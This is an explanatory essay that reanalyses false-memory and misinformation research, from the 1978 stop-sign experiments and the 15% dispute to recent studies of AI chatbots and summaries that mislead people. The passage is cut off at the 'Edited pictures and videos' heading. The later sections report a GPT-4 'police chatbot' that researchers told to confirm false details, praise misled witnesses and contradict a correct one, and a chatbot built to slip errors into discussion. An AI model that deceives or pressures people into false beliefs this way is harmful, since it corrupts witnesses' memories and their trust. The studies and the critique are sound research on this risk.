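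Raters looked for seven features in each transcript: acceptance of the event, elaboration beyond the suggestion, mental imagery, coherence, emotion, statements of remembering, and the absence of any rejection of the memory. The researchers then used acceptance, elaboration, imagery and rejection to define six categories:

| Category | Rule | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 11.1% |
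| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, elaboration and imagery | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with any elaboration and imagery | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but not enough of the other features for a memory | 23.0% |
| Rejected | A vivid account, but the participant denies having a memory | 10.4% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance | 36.2% |

The first three categories add up to the main result of 30.4%. Adding the "accepted" group brings the share who at least accepted the event to about 53%.

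Scoboria and colleagues did not require participants to say that they remembered the event, because people use the word "remember" differently and may say it to comply with the researchers. Of the 93 people with full or robust memories, 85 said they remembered the event, compared with 13 of the 36 with partial memories. If the definition had required an explicit statement, the rate would have been 23% instead of 30.4%.

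The "accepted" category also doesn't measure belief directly. In two of the studies, 116 participants rated how strongly they believed the event had happened, averaging 4.7 out of 8. These ratings did not differ significantly between the six categories. The analysis could have missed a real difference because each category had so few people, but some participants in the "no memory" group may well have believed in the event without showing it in the interview.

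### How the procedure changes the average

Scoboria and colleagues found a rate of 39.6% when the false story included personal details, such as the name of the participant's real teacher, and 24.0% when it did not. The rate was 37.3% when researchers asked participants to imagine the event and 19.0% when they did not. Studies that used faked photographs of the event had a slightly lower rate than those that did not, perhaps because a picture leaves participants less to imagine.

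Among the 89 people whose interviews used personal details and imagination but no faked photograph, 46.1% developed a false memory, compared with 26.3% of the other 334. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to these groups, and the studies the groups came from also differed in other ways, so the techniques may not explain the whole gap.

The overall rate of 30.4% is an average of these two groups, weighted by their size. If half of the 423 participants had received the most suggestive combination, and the rate in each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 36%, even though nobody would have been more suggestible. The pooled rate therefore partly depends on which experiments researchers chose to run, and some of these included conditions meant to produce few false memories. It also depends on which transcripts survived, because Scoboria and colleagues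 could not include four other studies whose transcripts no longer existed. Those studies reported an average rate of 39.5%, but under their own definitions.

These results also suggest that Shaw and Porter's 70% came mainly from their coding. Under Scoboria's scheme, 19 of their 60 participants (32%) had a false memory. Their interviews used personal details and imagination without a faked photograph, so the closest pooled rate is 46.1%. Shaw and Porter suggested that their rate was high partly because their only interviewer was outgoing and well trained in police interview tactics, but by this comparison the interviewer was not unusually successful.

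The procedure can also affect the coding. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews compared studies that used guided imagery with studies that did not. On average, 46% of participants in the studies with imagery reported some kind of image, speculation or memory, compared with 27% in those without. Yet participants' own ratings of belief and memory were similarly low in both. Participants who have spent several sessions picturing an event have more to describe, and a coder may mistake those descriptions for memories. The comparison is between different studies, so it is only suggestive.

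### Where 22%, 11% and 9% come from

Several later papers quote other figures from the analysis of eight studies. The most common is 22%, which combines the full and robust categories and leaves out partial memories. Wade and colleagues compare the 22% with Shaw and Porter's 70%. Drouin and colleagues call it the "average" rate, which could mislead readers who don't know that the average including partial memories is 30.4%. The review *False memories in forensic psychology* wrongly describes the 30% as people who had "accepted the suggested event", when about 53% had done so.

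Andrews and Brewin (2016) gave another pair of figures when they defended their own review in *False Memories and Free Speech*. They write that 11% of participants had "substantial" memories, an earlier name for the robust category, and a further 9% had "complete" ones, called full in the final paper. The 11% is correct, but in the final paper 10.8% of the sample had full memories and 8.5% had partial ones. Andrews and Brewin were citing an unpublished manuscript, so its figures may have changed. But critics who cited the same manuscript gave 22% for the two strongest categories together and 9% for partial memories, so Andrews and Brewin probably took the 9% from the wrong category. The error matters little to their argument, which was that their own estimate of 15% fell between the rate for the strictest category alone and the rate for the top two together. That is still true with the correct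 figures, 11% and 22%.

### The dispute over 15%

*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews) reviewed 22 datasets from experiments that tried to plant a false memory of a childhood event. On average, 47% of participants reported some recollective experience, a category that could include vague images and speculation. The average fell to 25% when the coding excluded images that participants did not experience as memories. It was 15% for full memories, which required a recollective experience and some evidence that the participant was confident in it.

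These three averages come from different sets of studies, because most teams had not coded their data in all three ways. Only eight of the 22 datasets contribute to the 15%. Shaw and Porter's study raises the first two averages but is not included in the third. The average therefore falls from 47% to 15% partly because the studies differ and partly because the definitions are stricter. In Scoboria's analysis, the fall from 30% to 22% to 11% comes from applying stricter rules to the same people.

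Brewin and Andrews also wrote that "the upper bound would seem to be about 15%". In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) objected that the experiments cannot set such a limit. Some experiments included conditions designed to produce few false memories, and false memories tend to become richer and more common with each interview. Participants usually meet a graduate student two or three times, whereas a therapist might repeat a suggestion for many weeks.

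Andrews and Brewin replied that they had allowed for several reasons why the true rate might be lower than the published rates. Studies that fail to plant memories may go unpublished, some of the events may really have happened, and researchers tend to identify more memories than participants report. In one study they reanalysed, 41% of the people whom observers judged to have a memory did not report one, while only 9% of those judged to have no memory reported one.

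These are good reasons to lower an estimate of what happened in the experiments, and the mall replication showed a similar gap between coders' and participants' judgments. But the 15% is still an average, not an upper bound. The eight datasets behind it gave rates from 3% to 26%, and a more suggestive procedure could produce a higher rate.

The two sides also disagree about whether laboratory results understate or overstate the danger in therapy. Andrews and Brewin argue that the experiments use an unusually powerful deception, because participants think a relative who was there has confirmed the event, which a therapist cannot do. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side has data comparing the two settings, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many therapy clients develop false memories.

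Nash and colleagues add that even 15% would be alarming, since regulators would quickly withdraw a drug that harmed that many people. A minority can be important, but a drug trial compares patients with people who took a placebo, and most of these experiments have no equivalent group. Scoboria and Mazzoni (2017), in *Invited commentary on Brewin and Andrews (2016)*, make the stronger objection that focusing on full memories neglects how belief affects behaviour. Someone who wrongly believes that a relative abused them may cut off contact without ever remembering abuse. For that outcome, the share of people who accept that the event happened is more useful than the 15%.

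### Quoting one rate for an AI

The same problems apply to any claim that an AI "implants" false memories in a certain percentage of people. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 200 people that they once phoned their bank about a missing card. Later, 60 accept that they did, and 20 of those 60 say they remember making the call. Only 10% of the 200 reported a memory, but a headline writer could count everyone who accepted the claim and report that the chatbot implanted a false memory in 30% of users. If 3% of a comparable group who were never told this also report remembering such a call, the chatbot's effect on memory is 7 percentage points.

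Even that figure applies only to the chatbot as the researchers set it up. If the developer told it to mention the user's real bank branch and ask them to picture the call, the rate could rise without any change to the underlying model. An average across many studies would have the same problem, because it would depend on how many used the more suggestive set-up. Anyone who quotes a rate should therefore say what counted as a memory, what the AI did to produce it, and how often the same outcome occurred without the AI.

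## Recognition tests after misleading information: what a wrong answer shows

Memory for a single detail is easier to score than memory for a whole event that researchers tried to plant, where judges have to decide from a transcript whether each participant's account amounts to a memory. Researchers show people an event, mention a wrong detail afterwards, and then ask them to pick out what they saw. Each answer is either right or wrong. But psychologists have argued since 1985 about what the wrong answers mean, because people can give the same wrong answer whether they lost the memory or never had it.

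### The 1978 experiments

The stop sign and yield sign example comes from Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. Their experiments consisted of an event, misleading information about it, and a test, and most later studies have copied these three stages.

In the first experiment, 195 students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign at the corner, and the rest saw a yield sign. All the students then answered 20 questions about the accident. One question was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", or at the yield sign in the other version. For 100 of the students, the question had the wrong sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students looked at pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen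 before. In the critical pair, only the sign differed.

Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so the misled students did worse than chance, although the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test.

The second experiment added a neutral group, whose question mentioned only an "intersection". Of the 30 students in each group, 21 chose correctly after an accurate question, 19 after a neutral one and 13 after a misleading one. Loftus and colleagues also checked whether the misled students remembered the real sign but chose the other one to please the researchers. They explained the study's purpose and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly then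 said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. Deliberate compliance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, though some students may have been reluctant to contradict an answer they had just given. We learn little from this check about students who had never noticed the sign, because they had no memory of it to report.

In the third experiment, 648 students took the test at different times, up to a week after the slides. Students who read a misleading question just before the test were correct less often (31.5%) than those who read it straight after the slides (46%). The neutral group's accuracy had fallen to chance within two days. Students who read the misleading question just before the test were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

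A fourth experiment tested whether people noticed the sign at all. Ninety students filled in a diagram of the scene immediately after seeing the slides, and 45% drew or named the correct sign. The figure was higher when the diagram included a car near the corner, which drew attention to that spot. Students who left the sign out may still have noticed it, but the result is also consistent with many of them having missed it.

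The last experiment used other objects, such as a pair of skis that the text called a shovel. Accuracy was 55.3% for details that the text got wrong and 70.8% for those it did not mention. The text was supposedly written by someone who had much more time to look at the slides, so an unsure participant had good reason to believe it.

Loftus and colleagues favoured the view that the new information becomes part of the person's memory of the event. They accepted that their data could not show whether it replaces the original detail or exists alongside it.

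### Wrong answers without a lost memory

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made a more basic objection, that the misleading information may not affect the original memory at all. Some people never store the sign, or they forget it before they read the text. If the text mentions a yield sign, they accept it because they have no memory that contradicts it, so accuracy falls even though the text hasn't impaired anyone's memory.

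A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Let *r* be the share of people who remember the original detail at the time of the test, and *a* the share of the others who follow the text. Everyone else guesses, and half of the guesses are right. If the text impairs nobody's memory, the expected accuracy on the standard two-choice test is:

- after a misleading text: r + (1 − r)(1 − a)/2
- after a neutral text: r + (1 − r)/2
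- after an accurate text: r + (1 − r)(1 + a)/2

Suppose half the people remember the sign and all the others follow the text, so r = 0.5 and a = 1. Of 100 people who read a misleading text, the 50 who remember the sign answer correctly and the other 50 answer wrongly. After a neutral text, 25 of the 50 who don't remember the sign guess correctly, so accuracy is 75%. After an accurate text, all 100 answer correctly. The misleading text therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points compared with a neutral text and by 50 points compared with an accurate one, without impairing anyone's memory of the sign.

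The first 1978 experiment fits this model with r = 0.16 and a = 0.40, which give 75% and 41%. Two adjustable numbers can match almost any two scores, so the fit is no evidence that the model is true. But it does show that the result could have occurred without any memory impairment. Even the 41% score, which is below chance, could have occurred this way, because people who don't remember the original detail do worse than guessing if they follow a wrong text.

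McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation, that people who had forgotten the sign relied on what they had just read, fits the later tests in the third experiment better than memory impairment does. Loftus and colleagues suggested that late misleading questions lowered accuracy so much because a weak memory is easier to alter. But after two days the neutral group was only guessing, so the students had almost no usable memory of the sign left to alter.

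### The modified test

McCloskey and Zaragoza designed a test to separate the two possibilities. Participants watched slides of a maintenance man who repairs a chair and then steals money and a calculator. Someone who saw him with a hammer might later read that he had a screwdriver. The standard test would offer the hammer and the screwdriver as answers. The modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the text.

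People who remember the hammer still choose it. Those who know only about the screwdriver can't choose it, so they have to guess, just like people who read a neutral text. Without impairment, both groups should therefore score:

r + (1 − r)/2

In the example with r = 0.5, each group should score 75%. If the text has damaged some memories of the hammer, the misled group should score lower.

In each of six experiments with the modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between the neutral and misled conditions. Scores averaged 74.5% and 71.5%, respectively. They also gave the standard test, which produced the usual large drop in the misled condition. They concluded that there was no good evidence that misleading information impairs memory for the original event.

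But the modified test is not very sensitive. Suppose a share *r* of people would have remembered the hammer, and the text causes a share *d* of them to forget it. About half of those who forget will still choose the hammer by guessing, so accuracy drops by only *rd*/2. If *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the drop is 5 percentage points, which an experiment with a few hundred answers could easily miss.

### What the pooled results add

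Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, combined the published results from the modified test. They excluded four comparisons in which nearly everyone answered correctly, leaving 44. Only 14 of these had shown a significant effect, but across all 44, accuracy averaged 71.7% after misleading information and 75.8% without it, a highly significant difference.

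Under the model above, these averages mean that about 52% of people in the control condition remembered the original detail, compared with 43% in the misled condition. So about one in six people who would have remembered the detail could not use that memory after receiving misleading information. This estimate is rough because it treats memory as all or nothing and combines very different experiments. Single studies so often found nothing because researchers would need about 1,800 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size.

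The drop also varies widely between studies. The five largest drops, of 12 to 18 points, all come from two publications about children's memory. Without these five comparisons, the average drop is 2.6 points. One of the two reported a significant effect in four-year-olds but none in eight-year-olds. The pooled average of 4 points is therefore a poor guide to how large a drop to expect in adult witnesses.

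Payne and colleagues also found larger effects where control accuracy was higher. This makes sense because misleading information can only damage a memory that exists. If control participants score 60%, only 20% of them remember the detail, and losing all of those memories would lower accuracy by just 10 points. Part of the pattern could be due to chance, since a control group that scores high by luck also makes the effect look larger. But luck should produce large effects in the opposite direction equally often, and the published studies contain very few of those.

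Such reversed results might have gone unpublished, but Payne and colleagues thought it implausible that there were as many of them as significant published effects. The average could also have been too high because studies that found no effect went unpublished, though 30 of the 44 published comparisons were not significant, so journals did publish such results.

A drop on the modified test could still mean either that the text altered or erased the original memory, or that the memory remains but is harder to retrieve. Payne and colleagues call both outcomes memory impairment. The difference matters for a witness because a good reminder might bring back a memory that is only harder to retrieve.

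### Asking about each detail separately

In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) pointed out another way to pass the modified test. A participant whose weakened memory leaves them unsure about the hammer may still be certain that there was no wrench, and so can choose correctly by ruling out the new item.

Tversky and Tuchin showed 72 students the office slides, which included a soft drink can and a magazine. Each student then read a description that gave the wrong brand or title for one of these and a neutral word for the other. If the can was a Coke, the text might call it a 7-Up. The test was a list of true-or-false statements instead of a choice between items. Mixed into the list were statements about Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist, a brand that appeared in neither the slides nor the text.

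| Item | Accepted after a neutral text | Accepted after a misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| The original (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| The one in the misleading text (7-Up) | – | 62% |
| A new one (Sunkist) | 24% | 24% |

Misled students were much less likely than the others to accept the original item (43% against 65%), but they rejected the new item just as often. Tversky and Tuchin argued that this pattern explains why McCloskey and Zaragoza had found no difference, since their participants may have forgotten what they saw while still knowing what they had not seen. Tversky and Tuchin took the lower acceptance rate as evidence that the text had interfered with the original memory.

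McCloskey and Zaragoza answered that a student who remembers only "7-Up", and assumes there was one can, will conclude that the Coke statement is false. Tversky and Tuchin replied that such a cluttered office could easily have held two cans, and that the psychologist Robert Belli had found much the same drop when he asked only one question about each item. But asking one question doesn't prevent the inference, because a person who has read about a 7-Up can still reject a Coke on that basis.

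The published percentages give a rough idea of how much this inference could explain. Students who read the neutral text accepted new items 24% of the time. If these were guesses by students who did not remember the original, and they would have guessed "true" for the original at the same rate, about 41% remembered it. Without impairment, those 41% should still accept the original after a misleading text, and the observed acceptance rate was slightly higher, at 43%. The whole drop could therefore have come from students with no memory of the Coke, but only if the text led nearly all of them to reject it. That is doubtful, because 14% of the misled students accepted neither Coke nor 7-Up, so they were not following the text. With only 72 students, though, the figures can't settle the matter.

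The experiment shows that people can remember both versions. Among the misled students, 19% said they had seen both the original item and the one from the text. A two-choice test would have forced them to pick one, and researchers would have counted any who picked the item from the text as having lost their memory of the original.

### Asking where the detail came from

Even a true-or-false test leaves some doubt about whether the 62% who accepted the 7-Up remembered seeing it. The researchers had told the students to answer from the slides, but some may have relied on the text because they believed it described the slides accurately. A source-judgement test lets students report this by asking where they came across each item.

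In 1994, Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane used such tests to find out whether misled people come to believe they remember seeing things that were only suggested to them. Some people said they had seen a detail in the original event when it had appeared only in the misleading information. A simple wish to agree with the text cannot easily explain this, because the test let them accept the detail as something they had read.

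These errors need a baseline too. In Tversky and Tuchin's true-or-false test, 62% accepted the brand in the text and 24% accepted a new brand, so the effect was 38 points. For a source test, the baseline is the share of people who say they saw the 7-Up without having read about it.

A source test shows what has happened to the suggested detail, not to the original one. Someone may wrongly believe that they saw a 7-Up and still remember the Coke. To find out whether they remember the Coke, researchers have to ask about it separately or use the modified test.

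### Recent experiments

Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), a team that included Loftus, repeated the third 1978 experiment online in *The misinformation effect*. Participants watched a car accident made with the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read a statement naming the wrong sign were again less accurate than controls on a two-choice test.

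The team then gave four options instead of two and let participants bet points on their answers according to their confidence. The effect was smaller but still present, and Wiechert and colleagues concluded that participants' wish to give the expected answer explains part of it. According to the formulas, the extra options could also have reduced the effect. With four options, people who guess are right only a quarter of the time, which lowers accuracy more in the neutral group because more of its members guess. In the example with r = 0.5 and a = 1, accuracy after a neutral text falls from 75% to 62.5%, while accuracy after a misleading text stays at 50%. The effect halves from 25 points to 12.5 although nobody remembers or believes anything different. A fairer test of the betting would keep the number of options the same.

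When a further experiment presented the misleading information before the accident instead of after it, the effect disappeared on the two-choice test. If people reported whichever version was more active in their minds, the order should have mattered less. The team therefore favoured explanations in which later information blocks the original memory or only one version survives. They also warned that the order itself may have caused the result. For one thing, people in the reversed condition had seen the sign more recently and read the false statement longer ago, so fewer of them would have needed to rely on the statement and fewer would have remembered it.

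The largest review so far, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, combines 1,998 results from 480 studies with 59,079 participants. Misleading information lowered accuracy by an average of 0.735 standard deviations, which is a substantial effect. But the results varied so widely that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena. It attributes them to both changes in memory and strategic decisions about how to answer.

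As in the earlier pooled analysis, the effect was larger where control participants were more accurate. McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation alone would predict the opposite on a standard test, because the drop compared with a neutral text, (1 − r)a/2, shrinks as more people remember the detail. The pattern is therefore evidence that misleading information impairs some memories. The evidence is weak, because the studies used different tests and materials, and chance variation in the control scores biases the result in the same direction.

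### Accepting a detail and losing a memory

Researchers define the misinformation effect differently. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* defines it as reduced accuracy, which any wrong answer can contribute to. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, describe it as "impairments in a person's memory". Treating the 0.735 as a measure of impairment would greatly overstate the evidence, most of which shows only that people gave more wrong answers.

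Whether a wrong answer involves a lost memory, a newly accepted detail or both depends on the questions that researchers ask:

| Test | Example | What a difference from a neutral group shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-choice | Was it a stop sign or a yield sign? | The text changed people's answers | Whether anyone lost a memory of the stop sign |
| Modified two-choice | Was it a stop sign or a no-entry sign? | Fewer people could use their memory of the stop sign | Whether that memory is gone or hard to retrieve, and whether people accept the yield sign |
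| Yes or no for each item | Was there a stop sign? Was there a yield sign? | The text changed which signs people accept | Whether people reject the stop sign because they forgot it or because they trust the text |
| Source judgement | Where did you come across the yield sign? | More people think they saw the suggested sign | Whether they still remember the stop sign |

For a court, the standard test may be enough to show that a witness who has read a faulty account is less reliable, whatever the cause. The other tests are needed to find out whether the witness can still recover the truth, including when the faulty account is an AI summary. Reminders won't help a witness who never noticed the sign.

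## Experiments in which chatbots, summaries and edited pictures alter what people report

Researchers who study AI and false memory have mostly kept the design of the 1978 stop-sign experiments, in which people see an event, receive false information about it and are then tested on the original. A group at the MIT Media Lab published three such experiments in 2024 and 2025, and researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington published another in 2026. Misleading AI material increased wrong answers in all four, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the experiments treated their comparison groups so differently.

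### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants played Pac-Man for a few minutes, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions about the robbery before the memory test. A survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The other two groups answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One chatbot followed a fixed script, and the other used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

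In the memory test, the researchers asked "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" and similar questions about the other false details, such as a robber's tattoo. Participants answered on a 7-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and every answer above the midpoint counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants took the same test again.

| Group | False answers at once | Excess over control | False answers after a week | Excess over control |
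|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Misleading survey | 21.6% | 10.8 points | 29.2% | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 16.0 points | 28.4% | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 25.6 points | 36.8% | 16.4 points |

This rule is lenient. Someone who thinks "probably, since the police seem to know about a car" and ticks 5 counts as much as someone who clearly pictures the car and ticks 7. The words "did you see" direct people to the video, but the scale gave them no way to say they had only read about the car. "Yes" was also the false answer for all five details, so a chatbot could raise the score just by making people more willing to agree. Comparing the groups on false details that nobody had suggested would test for this.

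Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the GPT-4 group as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer, so every false memory scores at least 1. The control group's average can be below 1 only if it includes zeros where there was no false memory. The average therefore rises when more people have a false memory, even if nobody is more confident in one.

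### The week after

According to the abstract, the number of false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot "remained constant" after a week. That is correct for the chatbot's users, but the control group's rate nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the groups fell from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The chatbot induced over three times as many false memories as the control condition in the paper's headline comparison, but 1.8 times as many after a week.

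After a week, the GPT-4 group still differed significantly from the control group but no longer from the survey or scripted-chatbot groups. Differences of 7.6 and 8.4 points from those two groups remained, and groups of fewer than 50 people are too small to rule out effects of that size. The decline in the difference from the control group is also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 17 to 34 points immediately and 7 to 26 points a week later.

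Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others, because the rates in both chatbot groups barely changed while those in the other two groups rose. But the control group first read about the five false details, including a car and a tattoo, in the first test, which could have raised its rate on the second test a week later. Its members had also had a week to forget the video, which left them with more to guess about. The chatbot users had already seen the details before the first test, so seeing them again probably had less effect. A control group that took only the later test would show how much the first test contributed.

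### Shares of answers and shares of people

The 50 people in the GPT-4 group gave 250 answers to the five critical questions, and 91 of those answers (36.4%) were false. The abstract correctly describes this figure as a share of users' responses, but the results section wrongly says that "36.4% of users were misled".

The number of people who gave at least one false answer must be higher than 36.4%. Each person's score is a whole number from 0 to 5, so the published averages and standard deviations allow only a limited range of possibilities:

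| Group | False answers out of 250 | People with at least one false answer, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 27 | 14 to 21 |
| Misleading survey | 54 | 35 to 45 |
| Scripted chatbot | 67 | 28 to 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 91 | 36 to 50 |

At least 72% of the GPT-4 chatbot's users and at least 70% of those who filled in the survey therefore gave a false answer. The chatbot drew 1.7 times as many false answers as the survey, but it may have done so by drawing more from each person it misled, while misleading hardly anyone whom the survey would not have misled. Chan and colleagues have published their raw data, so anyone can replace these ranges with exact counts.

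A police force would need the share of answers that were false to estimate errors in witness statements, but the share of people who gave at least one false answer to estimate how many witnesses an interview would affect. It should subtract the control group's figure from either one, because between 28% and 42% of the people who had encountered no misleading questions also gave at least one false answer.

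### What the chatbot told people

Both chatbots asked the same fixed questions as the survey, so GPT-4 generated only the replies. The researchers instructed it to describe false answers as "in line with the evidence" and often to add details. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot confirmed it, praised the participant's attention and added that the camera had probably filmed the car.

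The chatbot also challenged one participant who was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, saying that this did "not coincide with the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one. Someone who believes they are talking to a police system with access to records has a sensible reason to defer to it, whatever they remember.

Chan and colleagues connect their result with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. Confirming a witness's mistaken answer fits that description, but contradicting a witness who correctly doubts there was a tattoo is the opposite of sycophancy. The interviewer was also instructed to defend five falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots behave this way.

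The design also leaves the effect of the feedback mixed up with the effect of the AI:

| Source of the questions | No feedback | Feedback that supports the false details |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 21.6% | Not tested |
| Chatbot | 26.8% (scripted) | 36.4% (GPT-4) |
| Human interviewer | Not tested | Not tested |

The left-hand column comes closest to testing a chatbot on its own, and the 5.2-point difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was not significant. Most of the GPT-4 chatbot's advantage over the survey appeared when the researchers added feedback. Confirming feedback can have this effect without AI. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, citing experiments on witness interviews that Maria Zaragoza and others published in 2001.

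A survey that displays stock replies such as "Your answer is consistent with the evidence" would measure the effect of feedback without a chatbot. If its rate came close to 36.4%, the language model would have added little. A GPT-4 chatbot that only thanks people for their answers would measure the effect of fluent conversation without support for the falsehoods. Comparing AI with people would require human interviewers to type the same feedback.

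The statistical evidence for the difference between the two chatbots is also fairly weak. The p-value in the results section is 0.04, but it was adjusted for multiple comparisons with a less strict method than the Bonferroni correction specified in the methods section. With the Bonferroni correction, it would be about 0.2, and the difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the survey would only just remain significant.

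### AI summaries of a car accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno first examined how accurately AI systems summarise a video. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car reaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ only in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words.

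SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the event's central details, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles. The study used only two short clips, two models and one prompt, so these figures show what kinds of error can occur but are a poor guide to how often AI summaries go wrong in general.

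The memory experiment used a different error. The researchers edited an AI-generated summary to name either the right sign or the wrong one. Participants watched one of the clips, read a summary 24 to 48 hours later, and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Хусаинов (2026) reports in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report on the study, that 360 people started, 331 finished and 328 passed the attention checks. People who had read an accurate summary answered the critical question, about the sign, correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one.

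Each participant answered only one critical question, so in this study the share of answers equals the share of people. The two halves of the study are less closely related than the coverage implies. The most striking error in the summaries was an omission, while the experiment tested a substitution, yet SmarterArticles argues that the summaries showed errors "of exactly this kind" to be routine. Someone who reads a summary that omits the collision may well remember it anyway, since it is the only dramatic event in the clip. Testing that would require giving people the summaries as the models wrote them.

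### What 83.6% and 44.8% can show

Every participant read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The 38.8-point gap therefore combines the harm from a wrong summary with the help from a right one. A third group, whose summary mentioned only a junction, would separate the two effects.

The formulas in the previous section show that the two figures are compatible with no memory impairment at all. Adding the formulas for accurate and misleading texts gives 1 + r, and subtracting one from the other gives (1 − r)a, so:

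- r = 0.836 + 0.448 − 1 = 0.28
- a = (0.836 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.54

Out of 100 people, 28 would remember the sign when they take the test, 39 would not remember it and would follow the summary, and 33 would guess. After an accurate summary, the 28, the 39 and half of the guessers answer correctly, about 84 people in all. After a misleading summary, the 39 answer wrongly and only about 45 people answer correctly. A neutral summary should produce a score of 64%, so a misleading summary lowers the score by 19 points and an accurate one raises it by the same amount.

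It is plausible that only 28% would remember the sign a day or two later, since students in the third 1978 experiment who had read a neutral question were at chance within two days. But the results would be exactly the same if half of the participants remembered the sign before they read anything, about a third of the rest followed the text, and the misleading summary caused 43% of those who remembered the sign to choose the wrong one. So we cannot tell from the two percentages whether the share of memories lost was zero or nearly half.

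Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) nevertheless reports that misleading summaries "can rewrite human episodic memory" and that participants showed "severe memory impairment". SmarterArticles supports this reading, arguing that because participants were right 96.6% of the time about whether it was day or night, they "had not forgotten the video" and must have swapped one detail for another. Participants also averaged 91.4% on the 11 questions other than the one about the sign. But good memory for daylight is weak evidence about memory for the sign, because a person can hardly watch a street scene without noticing whether it is dark, and can easily miss a sign.

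A neutral group would split the 38.8 points, and it could also show that the misleading summary made some people answer wrongly who would otherwise have remembered the sign. It would show this if it scored above about 72%, because more than 45% of people would then have to remember the sign without a misleading summary, and fewer than 45% of misled readers chose the right one. Those people might still have remembered the stop sign and deferred to the text. The modified test removes that possibility by leaving out the suggested sign, but it would need a large sample. If 28% remember the sign and the summary erases half of those memories, accuracy falls only from 64% to 57%, and detecting that reliably takes roughly 750 people in each group. Asking each person about several altered details would reduce the number of people needed.

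### A chatbot that slips in errors

In 2025 the MIT group tested a chatbot that mixes false details into a discussion of something the user has just read. The experiment had 180 participants in five groups: a control group, two groups that read an honest or a misleading summary, and two that talked to an honest or a misleading chatbot. The researchers counted the false and correct memories participants then reported.

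This design is better than the witness interviews because it includes an honest chatbot. Both chatbot groups have a conversation, so the difference between them shows the effect of the false details. People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. Those who read the misleading summary reported slightly more than the control and honest groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The MIT Media Lab describes the misleading chatbot's rate as significantly higher than the rate for text-based misinformation.

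Sample size partly explains why the result for summaries was weak when Sim, Eiger and Kohno found a gap of 38.8 points for theirs. With about 36 people per group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology. Memories were also harder to alter in the study with the weak result, because its participants had read the original text shortly before, whereas the accident's witnesses had waited at least a day.

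Several things could explain why a chatbot misleads people more than a summary does. It can return to a false point, ask the user to respond to it and hold their attention for longer. To test whether the exchange itself matters, researchers could compare the chatbot with a summary that repeats each false detail as often and takes as long to read as the conversation lasts.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in what they correctly remembered, and Pataranutaporn told the Deccan Herald that misled participants retained less of the real information. In the witness interviews, by contrast, confidence in true memories hardly differed between groups. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean a weaker memory, because a reader who has seen two incompatible versions of an article has good reason to doubt both.

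### Edited pictures and videos

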